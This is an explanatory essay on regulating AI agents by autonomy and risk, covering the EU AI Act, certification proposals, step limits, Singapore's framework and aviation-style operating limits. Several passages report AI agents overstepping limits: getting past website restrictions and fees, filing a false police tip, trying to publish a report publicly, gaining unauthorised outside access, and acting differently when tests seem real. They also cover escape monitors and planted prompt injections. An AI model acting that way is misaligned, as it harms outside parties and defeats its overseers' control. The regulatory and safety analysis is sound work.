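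If the vendor sold the agent only for office work, an employer that uses it to rank job applicants changes the agent's purpose and legally becomes its provider. Even a small firm could take on a software manufacturer's duties this way, with a single typed instruction. The original vendor must normally help by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access, but the European Union's amendment still exempts vendors that have clearly specified that their system must not become a high-risk one. The employer would then have to document a system it did not build, with little help from the vendor. It should probably buy a tool made for hiring instead.

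If the same company developed both the agent and its model, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company. If a separate software firm built the agent on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises that firm. An employer that only uses the agent usually answers to its national authority in either case.

### What the tiers do not measure

An agent that ranks job applicants and then waits for a manager is high-risk, and so is one that ranks them, sends the rejections, books the interviews and works unsupervised through the weekend. An agent that manages the same company's files and payments alone for a week could be in the lowest tier, because none of its tasks is on the list of high-risk uses.

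The longer an agent works unsupervised, the more its errors accumulate. If it makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5% over 50 actions and more than 99% over 5,000. A person who checks the work every 50 actions could catch the first mistake before the agent builds on it. The agent's freedom to act also matters, since an agent that can only draft a payment can do less damage than one that can send it.

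The Act mentions autonomy but does not use it to set a system's tier. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) repeat the legal definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" without grading them. Human oversight of a high-risk system must suit the system's level of autonomy. The Commission can consider autonomy when it adds uses to Annex III or designates a model as a systemic risk. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the types of technology that notified bodies may assess.

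It makes sense to start with purpose because a law based on autonomy alone would burden many harmless programs. A spam filter, for example, works without supervision all year and harms almost nobody. Autonomy is also hard to measure. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the field has no standard way to do it, and warns that without one, regulators may apply the same rules to very different agents, obstructing some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight.

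A tier can combine several measurements, as SORA does with ground risk and air risk. AI law could score both what an agent is for and how much it can do before a person checks its work. The US state laws do not score individual agents this way either. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, but the duties still depend on the developer and the model.

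Because the Act relies on purpose, a system's risk tier can also lag behind changes in what the system does. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, object that risk-based rules typically judge a system by its intended use when it enters the market, and propose reassessing systems after major updates and long periods of use. The Act does require a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. But if an update lets an ordinary office agent work alone for a week instead of an hour, its purpose stays the same, so it remains outside the high-risk tier and its provider has no earlier assessment to repeat.

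## Proposals to certify AI agents by their degree of autonomy

Under the EU's AI Act, an office agent's risk tier depends on its task, regardless of how long it works alone. Several researchers have proposed measuring the agent's freedom to act, or its rate of failure, more directly. These research proposals and voluntary tools are not legally binding.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role. The examples below apply the paper's levels to an office agent that handles supplier invoices.

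| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the work and asks the agent to check a figure |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the invoices, and the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work but asks for preferences, such as which suppliers to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a signature for a large payment |
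| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every payment, or let a weak one do simple sums unattended. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

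To obtain an autonomy certificate, the developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This resembles a safety case, but it is meant to show that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy, not that it is safe. The third party, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case.

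The certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may run with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and other agents could read it before working with the agent. Testers could also use it to choose what to focus on, perhaps the agent's long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and how it decides when to ask for help at levels 2 and 3.

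A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, a developer that added a tool for editing databases would have to apply again, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

### Finding an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise a user helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

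This procedure partly measures competence, which the authors wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an agent never asks before paying an invoice and gets 30% of them wrong. It would fail alone and might pass only with close guidance from a user, so the evaluation could place it at level 2. In ordinary use, it would still pay invoices without asking. A better test would count how often an agent acts alone when it should have asked. Under the 3/*n* rule used for flight testing, an agent would need to make about 3,000 payments without a lapse to show that it skips a required approval less than once in 1,000.

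Level 4 also depends on users reading what they approve. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of rubber-stamping but do not resolve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of the problem. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

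Anthropic benefits if customers can leave its product running, and the testers were not working on their own code, but the gap is still too large to ignore. An agent with the automated check involves its user less, so it is closer to level 5, yet it stopped far more of the dangerous commands. The levels describe the user's part in the work and do not reliably rank agents by danger.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably just want a different plan, but people may supervise better when judging a whole plan than when judging one command at a time. If so, a level 3 agent that discusses its plan could get more useful oversight than a level 4 agent that asks for approvals.

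### One product at several levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five autonomy levels to 30 products on the market at the end of 2025. Many products spanned several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4, depending on the request. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while a customer designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email.

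A certificate for such a product would need a separate entry for each mode. If it gave only the highest level, a buyer would learn little about the other modes. Developers would also have little third-party testing to build on, since Staufer and colleagues found it documented for only three of the 30 products. They found none for Perplexity's Comet browser, which operates at levels 4 and 5.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil object in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) that the user-role levels come with no procedure for weighing consequences. They first rate an agent's capability from 1 to 5, which caps its autonomy. Reviewers then lower the permitted autonomy until they consider the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the application. Reversibility matters a great deal in this assessment. A programmer can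 undo a coding agent's change to a repository, but nobody can undo a command that has already altered a chemical process.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second scale, agency, to Feng's autonomy levels. It covers what an agent can reach and whether its actions are reversible. An agent that reads files all weekend would score high for autonomy and low for agency, while one that sends payments only on command would score the reverse. With separate scores, a regulator can tell which of the two to reduce.

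### A limit on consecutive steps

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without consulting a person. Osogami, an IBM researcher, is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. In the simplest version, agents may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk. After *T* actions, they must stop or consult a person.

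The general criterion gives each action sequence *z* an unknown risk score *g*(*z*), and the sequence is acceptable if the score is zero or less. Osogami assumes that similar sequences have similar scores, so that two scores never differ by more than the distance *d* between the sequences. Let *Z*₀ be a set of sequences known to score −*ε* or less. A new sequence *z* is then acceptable if

*d*(*z*, *z*₀) ≤ *ε* for at least one *z*₀ in *Z*₀

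A regulator would therefore have to choose a reference set, a way to measure distance and a safety margin *ε*.

Suppose the office agent has a long, clean record of running sequences of up to 20 steps, and the regulator accepts that all such sequences score −1 or less. The distance between two sequences is their difference in length, and the margin is 1. A sequence of 21 steps is at distance 1 from one of 20, so its score cannot exceed zero and the agent may run it. A sequence of 22 steps could score as high as 1, so the agent may not run it. If runs of 21 steps go well for long enough, the regulator can add them to the reference set and raise the limit to 22.

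Osogami prefers to assess agents by their actions rather than their training compute because agents gain much of their ability from computation while they run, for example by searching through many possible plans. This computation is hard to measure because several copies of an agent can work in parallel, one agent can reuse another's stored results, and continued learning makes training hard to separate from use.

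Other safety research labels certain states of the environment as unsafe. Osogami considers this impractical in the open world, because an agent observes only a small part of its surroundings and nobody can list every state that might lead to a catastrophe. But developers decide which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record the actions it takes. Developers would file the list of possible actions, the step limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The step count could exclude internal reasoning and cover only actions with outside effects, such as sending an email.

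### Weaknesses of the step limit

Length is a crude measure of how similar two sequences of actions are, since reading 20 confidential files takes 20 steps and emailing them all to a competitor adds only one. Osogami assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe from a safe state, and would ban giving agents any action that could, such as launching a nuclear weapon. That assumption is more plausible for human extinction than for ordinary harms, since one email can leak a company's secrets.

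The evidence would also be limited, because an agent with ten kinds of action has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and any record would cover only a tiny fraction of them. Developers would also have an incentive to define a step broadly. For example, an agent that can write and run a program might delete 10,000 files in one step. The regulator would therefore have to check the definition of a step as carefully as the limit on steps.

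If a regulator raised the limit by one step a month, going from 20 to 1,000 steps would take about 82 years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but users already let agents run for much longer. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time, which is over 240 steps at one action every ten seconds. A regulator could instead double the limit at each review, reaching 1,280 steps after six reviews, but every doubling would need a larger safety margin.

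Digital Watch also reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something looks unusual, even though they approve fewer individual steps. A step limit does not measure this kind of supervision, and a person can satisfy it by clicking "approve" every 20 steps without reading, because each click restarts the count.

When several agents work together, Osogami would count their combined actions, since ten agents taking 20 steps each could otherwise do 200 steps of work within the limit. Osogami has no solution for agents that combine their efforts by chance.

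### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure and adjust an agent's tendencies from inside its language model. They use "agency" for three traits, which differ from the capacity to act that Feng and colleagues mean by the word:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the agent keeps its preferences from one task to the next.
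- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking.
- **Goal persistence** is how hard it keeps trying when its first approach fails.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple formula, called a probe, to read a property from those numbers. Earlier researchers used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age and education. Boddy and Joseph propose training probes for the three traits and connecting them to "agency sliders".

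An operator would set a target between −1 and 1 for each trait. If the probe's reading differed from the target, the software would add *αv* to the activations *h*, where *v* is the direction associated with the trait and *α* is the size of the correction. A bank might set the target for independent operation low for an agent that approves loans and higher for one that summarises news.

If an AI agent's degree of agency could be measured from its internal activations, regulators could require tests before deployment and limit agency in each domain, with an absolute ceiling to prevent society-wide disasters. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher measured agency. The main advantage of this approach is that an agent may find it harder to disguise its activations than to behave well during a test.

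Boddy and Joseph report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the sliders would work. Lowering one trait might also make the agent worse at its job. A company that rents a model over the internet can't see the model's activations, so it would normally need the supplier's help to use the sliders.

Choosing the limits would also be difficult. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might have low independence but high goal persistence, for reliability. But persistence can be dangerous. In one internal incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Only an automated check stopped it. A regulator would need evidence of which traits cause harm in each setting before choosing numerical limits.

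### A tested failure rate

The statistical tests that Levy and Perl propose for neural networks would limit how often a system fails, regardless of its autonomy. The developer would use its test results to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system would receive a certificate only if that bound did not exceed the failure probability that an authority publicly accepts.

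If a system can fail in several conditions, the authority would treat *δ* as a budget:

*ω*₁*P*₁ + *ω*₂*P*₂ + … ≤ *δ*

Each *P* is the failure rate in one condition, and each *ω* is the fraction of time that condition is present. Suppose a braking camera is allowed at most one failure per million hours. Glare is present 10% of the time and causes four failures per million hours of glare, so it adds 0.4 failures per million hours overall. A scratched lens is present 1% of the time and causes 20 failures per million hours with the scratch, so it adds 0.2. Sensor noise is always present and adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, so the camera passes.

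Levy and Perl's case study is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours. The study describes the procedure but gives no measured failure rates. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a full validation would need a deployed system.

Their calculation would also require an enormous sample. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/*α*) ÷ 2*n*) to the failure rate estimated from *n* images, where *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. Even with no failures, reducing the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. A limit of one in 1,000 needs only 2.3 million images, so the method is practical for modest limits but not for the aviation-style limit in the case study.

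The proposal fits AI agents less well than cameras. The normal-curve assumption behind its tool, RoMA, often fails when testers add typing errors to text. In one comparison with exact results, RoMA's estimate was off by only 0.17 percentage points, but it lacked the formal guarantee a certificate needs. The certificate also would not cover deliberate attacks, a serious gap for agents that read emails and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions. Staufer and colleagues found known security incidents or concerns for eight of the 30 products they reviewed.

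The public failure limit is the most useful part of the proposal. If an authority allowed the office agent one wrong payment per 1,000, a customer or an auditor could check the agent's records against that limit, even without RoMA.

### Scoring twelve risks

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a tool that companies can already use on their own agents. The company scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, data sensitivity, reversibility and the number of people a failure could affect. The company also assigns the agent one of Feng's five levels.

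An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it has at least one score of 3 or is at autonomy level 5. It goes into Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and into Tier 1 if all its scores are 1. The recommended controls range from documentation and logs in Tier 1 to outside validation and continuous monitoring in Tier 3. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, with a threshold of 1.5 between the lower tiers, but the average never changes the result because any agent that averages 1.5 or more must already have at least one score of 2 or higher.

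ARC puts few agents in the lowest tier. None of its seven examples is in Tier 1, not even a program that only suggests code while a developer types. Under ARC's own guide to coding assistants, such a program should be in Tier 1, but it scores 2 because it remembers the session and sees confidential code. A company that used ARC for all its software would therefore apply Tier 2 controls, such as kill switches and enhanced monitoring, to some of its simplest programs.

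Liu and colleagues' example of a transaction agent has the opposite problem. They describe it as executing purchases and payments, yet give it 1 for authority to act, the score for a read-only or advisory system. Under their rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. A company that wants to avoid outside validation could easily underscore its own agent in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

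The rationale for ARC's single-score rule is that low risks elsewhere should not cancel out a high one. This is a good principle, and SORA follows a similar one. But SORA has six levels, so a moderately high score need not put a flight in the top one. ARC has only three, so it treats an AI adviser that reads medical records much like an unsupervised robot.

### Who certifies and what voids the certificate

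| Proposal | What it measures | Who decides | What ends or reopens the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement | A third party | A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment |
| Osogami | Consecutive actions without a person | A regulator, from the developer's filing | No rule given |
| Boddy and Joseph | Three traits inside the model | Regulators set limits, but no certifier is named | No rule given |
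| Levy and Perl | The failure rate within stated conditions | An authority sets the limit and the developer tests against it | A material update, new conditions or a failed retest |
| Liu and colleagues | Twelve risk scores | The company itself, without a certificate | New capabilities, tools or uses |

Feng's certificate is the most independent, but frequent software updates would make it hard to maintain. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. An update to one of those models could void the certificates of many products at once and leave certifiers with a backlog.

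*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that certification schemes for agents lack a formal procedure for renewal or emergency withdrawal. It also warns that without a standard benchmark, certificates from different auditors would not be comparable. A developer could then choose the auditor with the easiest test.

*Soei* (2026) suggests a faster procedure for coding agents. An agent would earn each level by meeting set measures of reliability, and would lose it automatically if repeated tests or live use showed a decline, for example after a model upgrade. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would also require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level. Together, these ideas could shorten the queue, because software would rerun the tests and certifiers would examine only the agents that got worse. An independent body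 would still need to choose the tests and keep some secret, or developers could tune their agents to pass.

### Licences for frontier developers

In 2023 the debate focused more on who could build powerful models than on how long an agent could run alone. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar appeal, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a similar federal regime with tiers.

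Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar revived the idea in a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies would need the department's permission for "advanced" AI work, a term the department would define, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

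A common objection is that licences entrench large firms. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that restricting advanced AI to licensed companies would benefit only established ones. As with Part 108's certificates, the fixed costs would burden small companies most. If a licence cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

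Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt most small firms, which build on other companies' models instead of training the largest ones. The objections that a licence is unenforceable and that it is a barrier to competition are also in some tension, since a rival could ignore a rule that nobody enforces. But a partly enforced licence could still burden small firms that obey the law while missing those that don't.

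The reply works well for licences on the largest models, but less well for autonomy certificates, because small firms build many of the agents. If each certificate cost $200,000 and a start-up needed a new one for each of four model updates a year, it would pay $800,000 a year for a single product. Certifiers could reduce this cost by assessing each underlying model once and letting every agent built on it reuse the results. They could also exempt agents that can only read public information or draft text.

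Licensing also requires a clear idea of what the licence covers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare frontier AI with products such as medicines, which regulators approve on the basis of required experiments. They argue that simple approval rules would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define and the risks are deeply uncertain. Agents are even harder to define, because a customer can change their tools or instructions after buying them.

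Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favours third-party audits and reports of harmful incidents, which would let a government learn about risks without creating a large new agency. The reports could also support certification if they recorded the agent's permissions and how many actions it took before the failure. With enough reports, a regulator could check whether longer runs are more dangerous before setting a step limit.

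## Whether aircraft-style limits can work for AI agents

A drone's geofence is defined by coordinates, but an AI agent that works through software has no position to check against them. It does need accounts, tools and permissions, which someone has to grant, so an operator can limit what the agent can reach and do by restricting them.

### Limits that can replace a geofence

The table gives examples for an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

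| Limit on | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The agent has its own login and cannot use the finance director's | The company's identity system |
| Data | It can read invoices but not personnel files | Database permissions |
| Websites | It can reach the bank and three suppliers' portals | A network filter |
| Spending | It can pay up to $1,000 at a time and $20,000 a day | The bank or payment service |
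| Run time | Its login expires after an hour | The service that issues the login |
| Irreversible actions | It cannot pay a new supplier until a person agrees | The payment system, which holds the payment |

All of these limits work outside the model. A language model can only write a request, such as an order to pay a supplier $800, which ordinary software then carries out. A company can put a checking program between the model and that software. The program identifies the agent, compares the request with the agent's limits, and then allows it, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it. The outcome of this check doesn't depend on what the model has read or concluded, much as NASA's Safeguard could end a drone's flight without the autopilot's help.

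An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker than a limit that blocks the action. Telling an agent not to spend more than $1,000 resembles geo-awareness in a drone, because the agent receives the information but can still spend more.

A checking program also fails if the agent has a way around it. For example, an agent that can use a browser where the finance director is logged in has all of the director's permissions, whatever its own account allows.

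Most limits need to be combined with others. An agent that can pay only $1,000 at a time could still make 500 payments in a morning, so it also needs a daily spending limit. A one-hour limit on run time does little to restrict an agent that acts once a second, since it could still take 3,600 actions. A list of permitted websites does not stop an agent from submitting the wrong form on one of them.

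A daily spending limit makes it possible to estimate the worst loss:

largest loss ≈ spending limit per day × days until someone notices

The most an agent can lose is roughly its daily spending limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices a problem. EASA's margin for a drone includes a similar term, speed multiplied by reaction time. If an accountant checks the bank statement every morning, an agent with a $20,000 daily limit can lose about $20,000. If nobody notices for 60 days, it can lose $1.2 million. A company that checks weekly and can afford to lose $100,000 should set the limit at about $14,000 a day. This calculation doesn't work for confidential data, because one email can release all of it.

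### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore launched its guidance on AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

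IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to do it. It recommends limiting both by giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires and having it follow a set procedure where one exists. It also recommends that the operator be able to take the agent offline.

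IMDA prefers fixed rules to prompts, so if an agent should not use a tool, the operator should block the tool rather than just tell the agent to avoid it. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that identity systems still handle this badly when one agent serves several people or creates other agents.

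An agent should need a person's approval before taking high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse by default. IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving requests without reading them, or that the agent makes few bad requests. A company could tell the difference by including a few test requests that anyone paying attention would refuse.

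IMDA advises operators to test the whole workflow repeatedly before deployment, including whether the agent asks for approval when it should, and then to introduce the agent gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It planned to extend them to other agencies and later to contractors. Robotaxi areas in California also expand in stages, but an outside authority approves each stage.

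One of IMDA's case studies describes a scheme similar to risk tiers. Dayos, a software company, scores its IT support tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves the lowest tier, 60% of tickets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. The scheme is sensible, but it questionably counts access requests as fully reversible, even though people can remember what they read in a file after their access is withdrawn.

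The framework lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. An aviation authority would make that decision, because the people under a drone have no say in the operator's choice. The case studies come from the companies they cover and describe controls in much more detail than failure rates.

### Anthropic's reports of unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude got past restrictions that included limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and tokens or fees that controlled access to data. It also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified them and judged the real-world impact minimal.

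Detection could be slow. In July, Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic has since suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). This is the simplest limit available and probably the right one until the company can detect such actions sooner.

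More serious cases were already known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found no other cases as severe.

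A search like that finds mistakes only after they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor meant to prevent them. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor resembles Safeguard's terminate signal, but it has to interpret behaviour rather than just measure a distance, so its error rate matters more.

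### A payments agent in four decisions

Suppose a software company wants to sell an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and its first customer is a wholesaler that pays 200 of them a day. Suppose also that an authority makes the same four decisions about the agent that regulators make about drones.

| Decision | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design safe? | A list of the agent's tools, and results from simulated invoices | A trace from each requirement to the part of the model that meets it, and proof against new kinds of fraud |
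| Is the wholesaler competent? | A named person in charge, training records and approvers' response times | An accepted pass mark for human oversight |
| What are the operating limits? | Direct tests of whether the payment system refuses forbidden payments | A way to detect a wrong payment that stays within every limit |
| May the company sell it widely? | Payment records and complaints from early customers | Comparable incident data from other vendors, and the effect of one fault on all customers |

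At the design stage, the developer has an advantage over a drone maker because it can test many copies of the agent at once. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 simulated payments without an error would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 is wrong. A hundred copies, each taking a minute per invoice, would finish the test in 50 hours. At an error rate of one in 100,000, the wholesaler would see a wrong payment about once every 500 working days. But this estimate applies only to invoices like the simulated ones, and a fraudster will try to send a different kind.

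The wholesaler's approvers need testing too. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents showed how readily people approve dangerous commands, so a signature on a large payment is weak evidence that the approver checked it. The wholesaler could mix 30 false invoices into a month's work. If the approvers caught all 30, it could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about one in ten false invoices.

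IMDA describes a real system that applies similar operating limits. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use and caps expense claims and the total bank transfer. Separate secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them.

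An inspector could test such a system by attempting forbidden actions, without understanding the model. This makes the operating limits the best-supported part of the case. They would still miss some problems, such as a false $900 invoice from an approved supplier, which breaks no rule in the wholesaler's system.

Commercial permission could start with 100 customers of the wholesaler's size. They would make 20,000 payments a day and reach 300,000 in 15 days, this time with real invoices. With 5,000 customers, the same error rate would mean up to ten wrong payments a day, which an insurer could cover. An insurer might not be able to cover a fault that sent every customer's payments to one fraudster, and good results from the first 100 customers would not rule out such a fault.

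### Five differences from aircraft

An aircraft type certificate describes a fixed design, but an agent changes whenever its developer updates the model, and often when a customer rewrites its instructions. IMDA advises a full governance review for a change of model and a lighter one for prompt refinements, but warns that small modifications can have large effects in complex systems. A defender of the aircraft approach can reply that software is easier to keep unchanged than a machine. A developer can keep an exact copy of the approved version, which won't wear out, and an inspector can check that a customer is running it. External limits also continue to apply after an update, since a bank that refuses payments above $1,000 will refuse them from any model.

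A second difficulty is measuring harm. SORA counts deaths per flight hour, but an agent can cause several kinds of harm, such as sending money to the wrong account, leaking a file or filing a false report. In tests that IMDA describes, an agent helping people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. A simple count of these errors would give a birthday the same weight as a medical diagnosis.

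A rate measured in one setting can also be hard to apply to another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off and the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network, so regulators can infer almost nothing from the figure about an agent that pays invoices.

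Regulators could begin with the uses where failures can be counted meaningfully, since they do not need one rate for all agents. Wrong payments are easier to count than a drone's losses of control because they are easy to define and leave records at two banks. For less obvious harms, Anthropic argues that concrete cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, let evaluators measure similar failures.

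An agent's environment also has less definite boundaries. A runaway drone can fly only until its battery runs out, but an agent with a browser can open any public website, and strangers can plant instructions in what it reads. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that even the people who set up an environment can be wrong about its boundaries.

Software boundaries can be more exact than physical ones. A $1,000 payment limit needs no buffer, because a payment system has no wind, satellite error or stopping distance. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, though models did make use of configuration errors. Operators can check for such errors before each run by trying to connect to an outside site themselves. This argument is convincing for an agent with a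 few narrow tools, but much less so for one that can use a computer as freely as a person.

Copies of an agent may not fail independently. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents with the same underlying model, and each has a 1% chance per year of falling for a new type of false invoice. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose money each year, and a year with more than 25 victims is extremely unlikely. If all the agents share one weakness, no company loses money in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 do. The average number of losses per year is the same, yet an insurer that could easily pay ten claims might not survive 1,000 at once. For the same reason, a second agent that checks the first adds little protection if both use the same model.

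Aircraft of the same type can share a design flaw, as copies of an AI model can. After the 737 MAX crashes, authorities grounded the whole type. A developer could withdraw a faulty agent from every customer within minutes, if it knew about the fault. Customers can also use checks that do not share the agent's weakness. For example, a bank that waits a day before sending the first payment to any new account gives people time to notice a fraud that fooled every copy of the model.

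The most serious difference from aircraft is that an agent may behave differently in a test than in use, because a language model can detect signs that its surroundings are artificial. To find out how much this mattered in the security incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely, so a mistaken belief that the setting was simulated did not fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

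Test results can also mislead when a system cannot detect that it is being tested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

A trial on live work would answer much of this objection. For a month, the wholesaler's agent could propose a payment for every real invoice, while staff made the actual payments without seeing its proposals. The agent would have few signs that this was a trial, and the invoices would be like those it would later handle. The trial could not show how the agent reacts to the consequences of its own payments, such as a supplier's complaint, so the wholesaler would still need low limits at first.

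### Sector law, a general regime and resilience

Authorities could set limits for agents within existing sector law. A financial regulator would oversee agents that move money, and a medical regulator would oversee those that advise on treatment. The EU already takes this approach to AI safety components in aircraft and vehicles. The limits would then be set by people who know how much harm an error can do in their field. An error rate that is tolerable for booking meetings would be alarming for prescribing drugs. Lawmakers would also not have to define "agent" in general, and a company could not escape its ordinary duties by giving the work to software.

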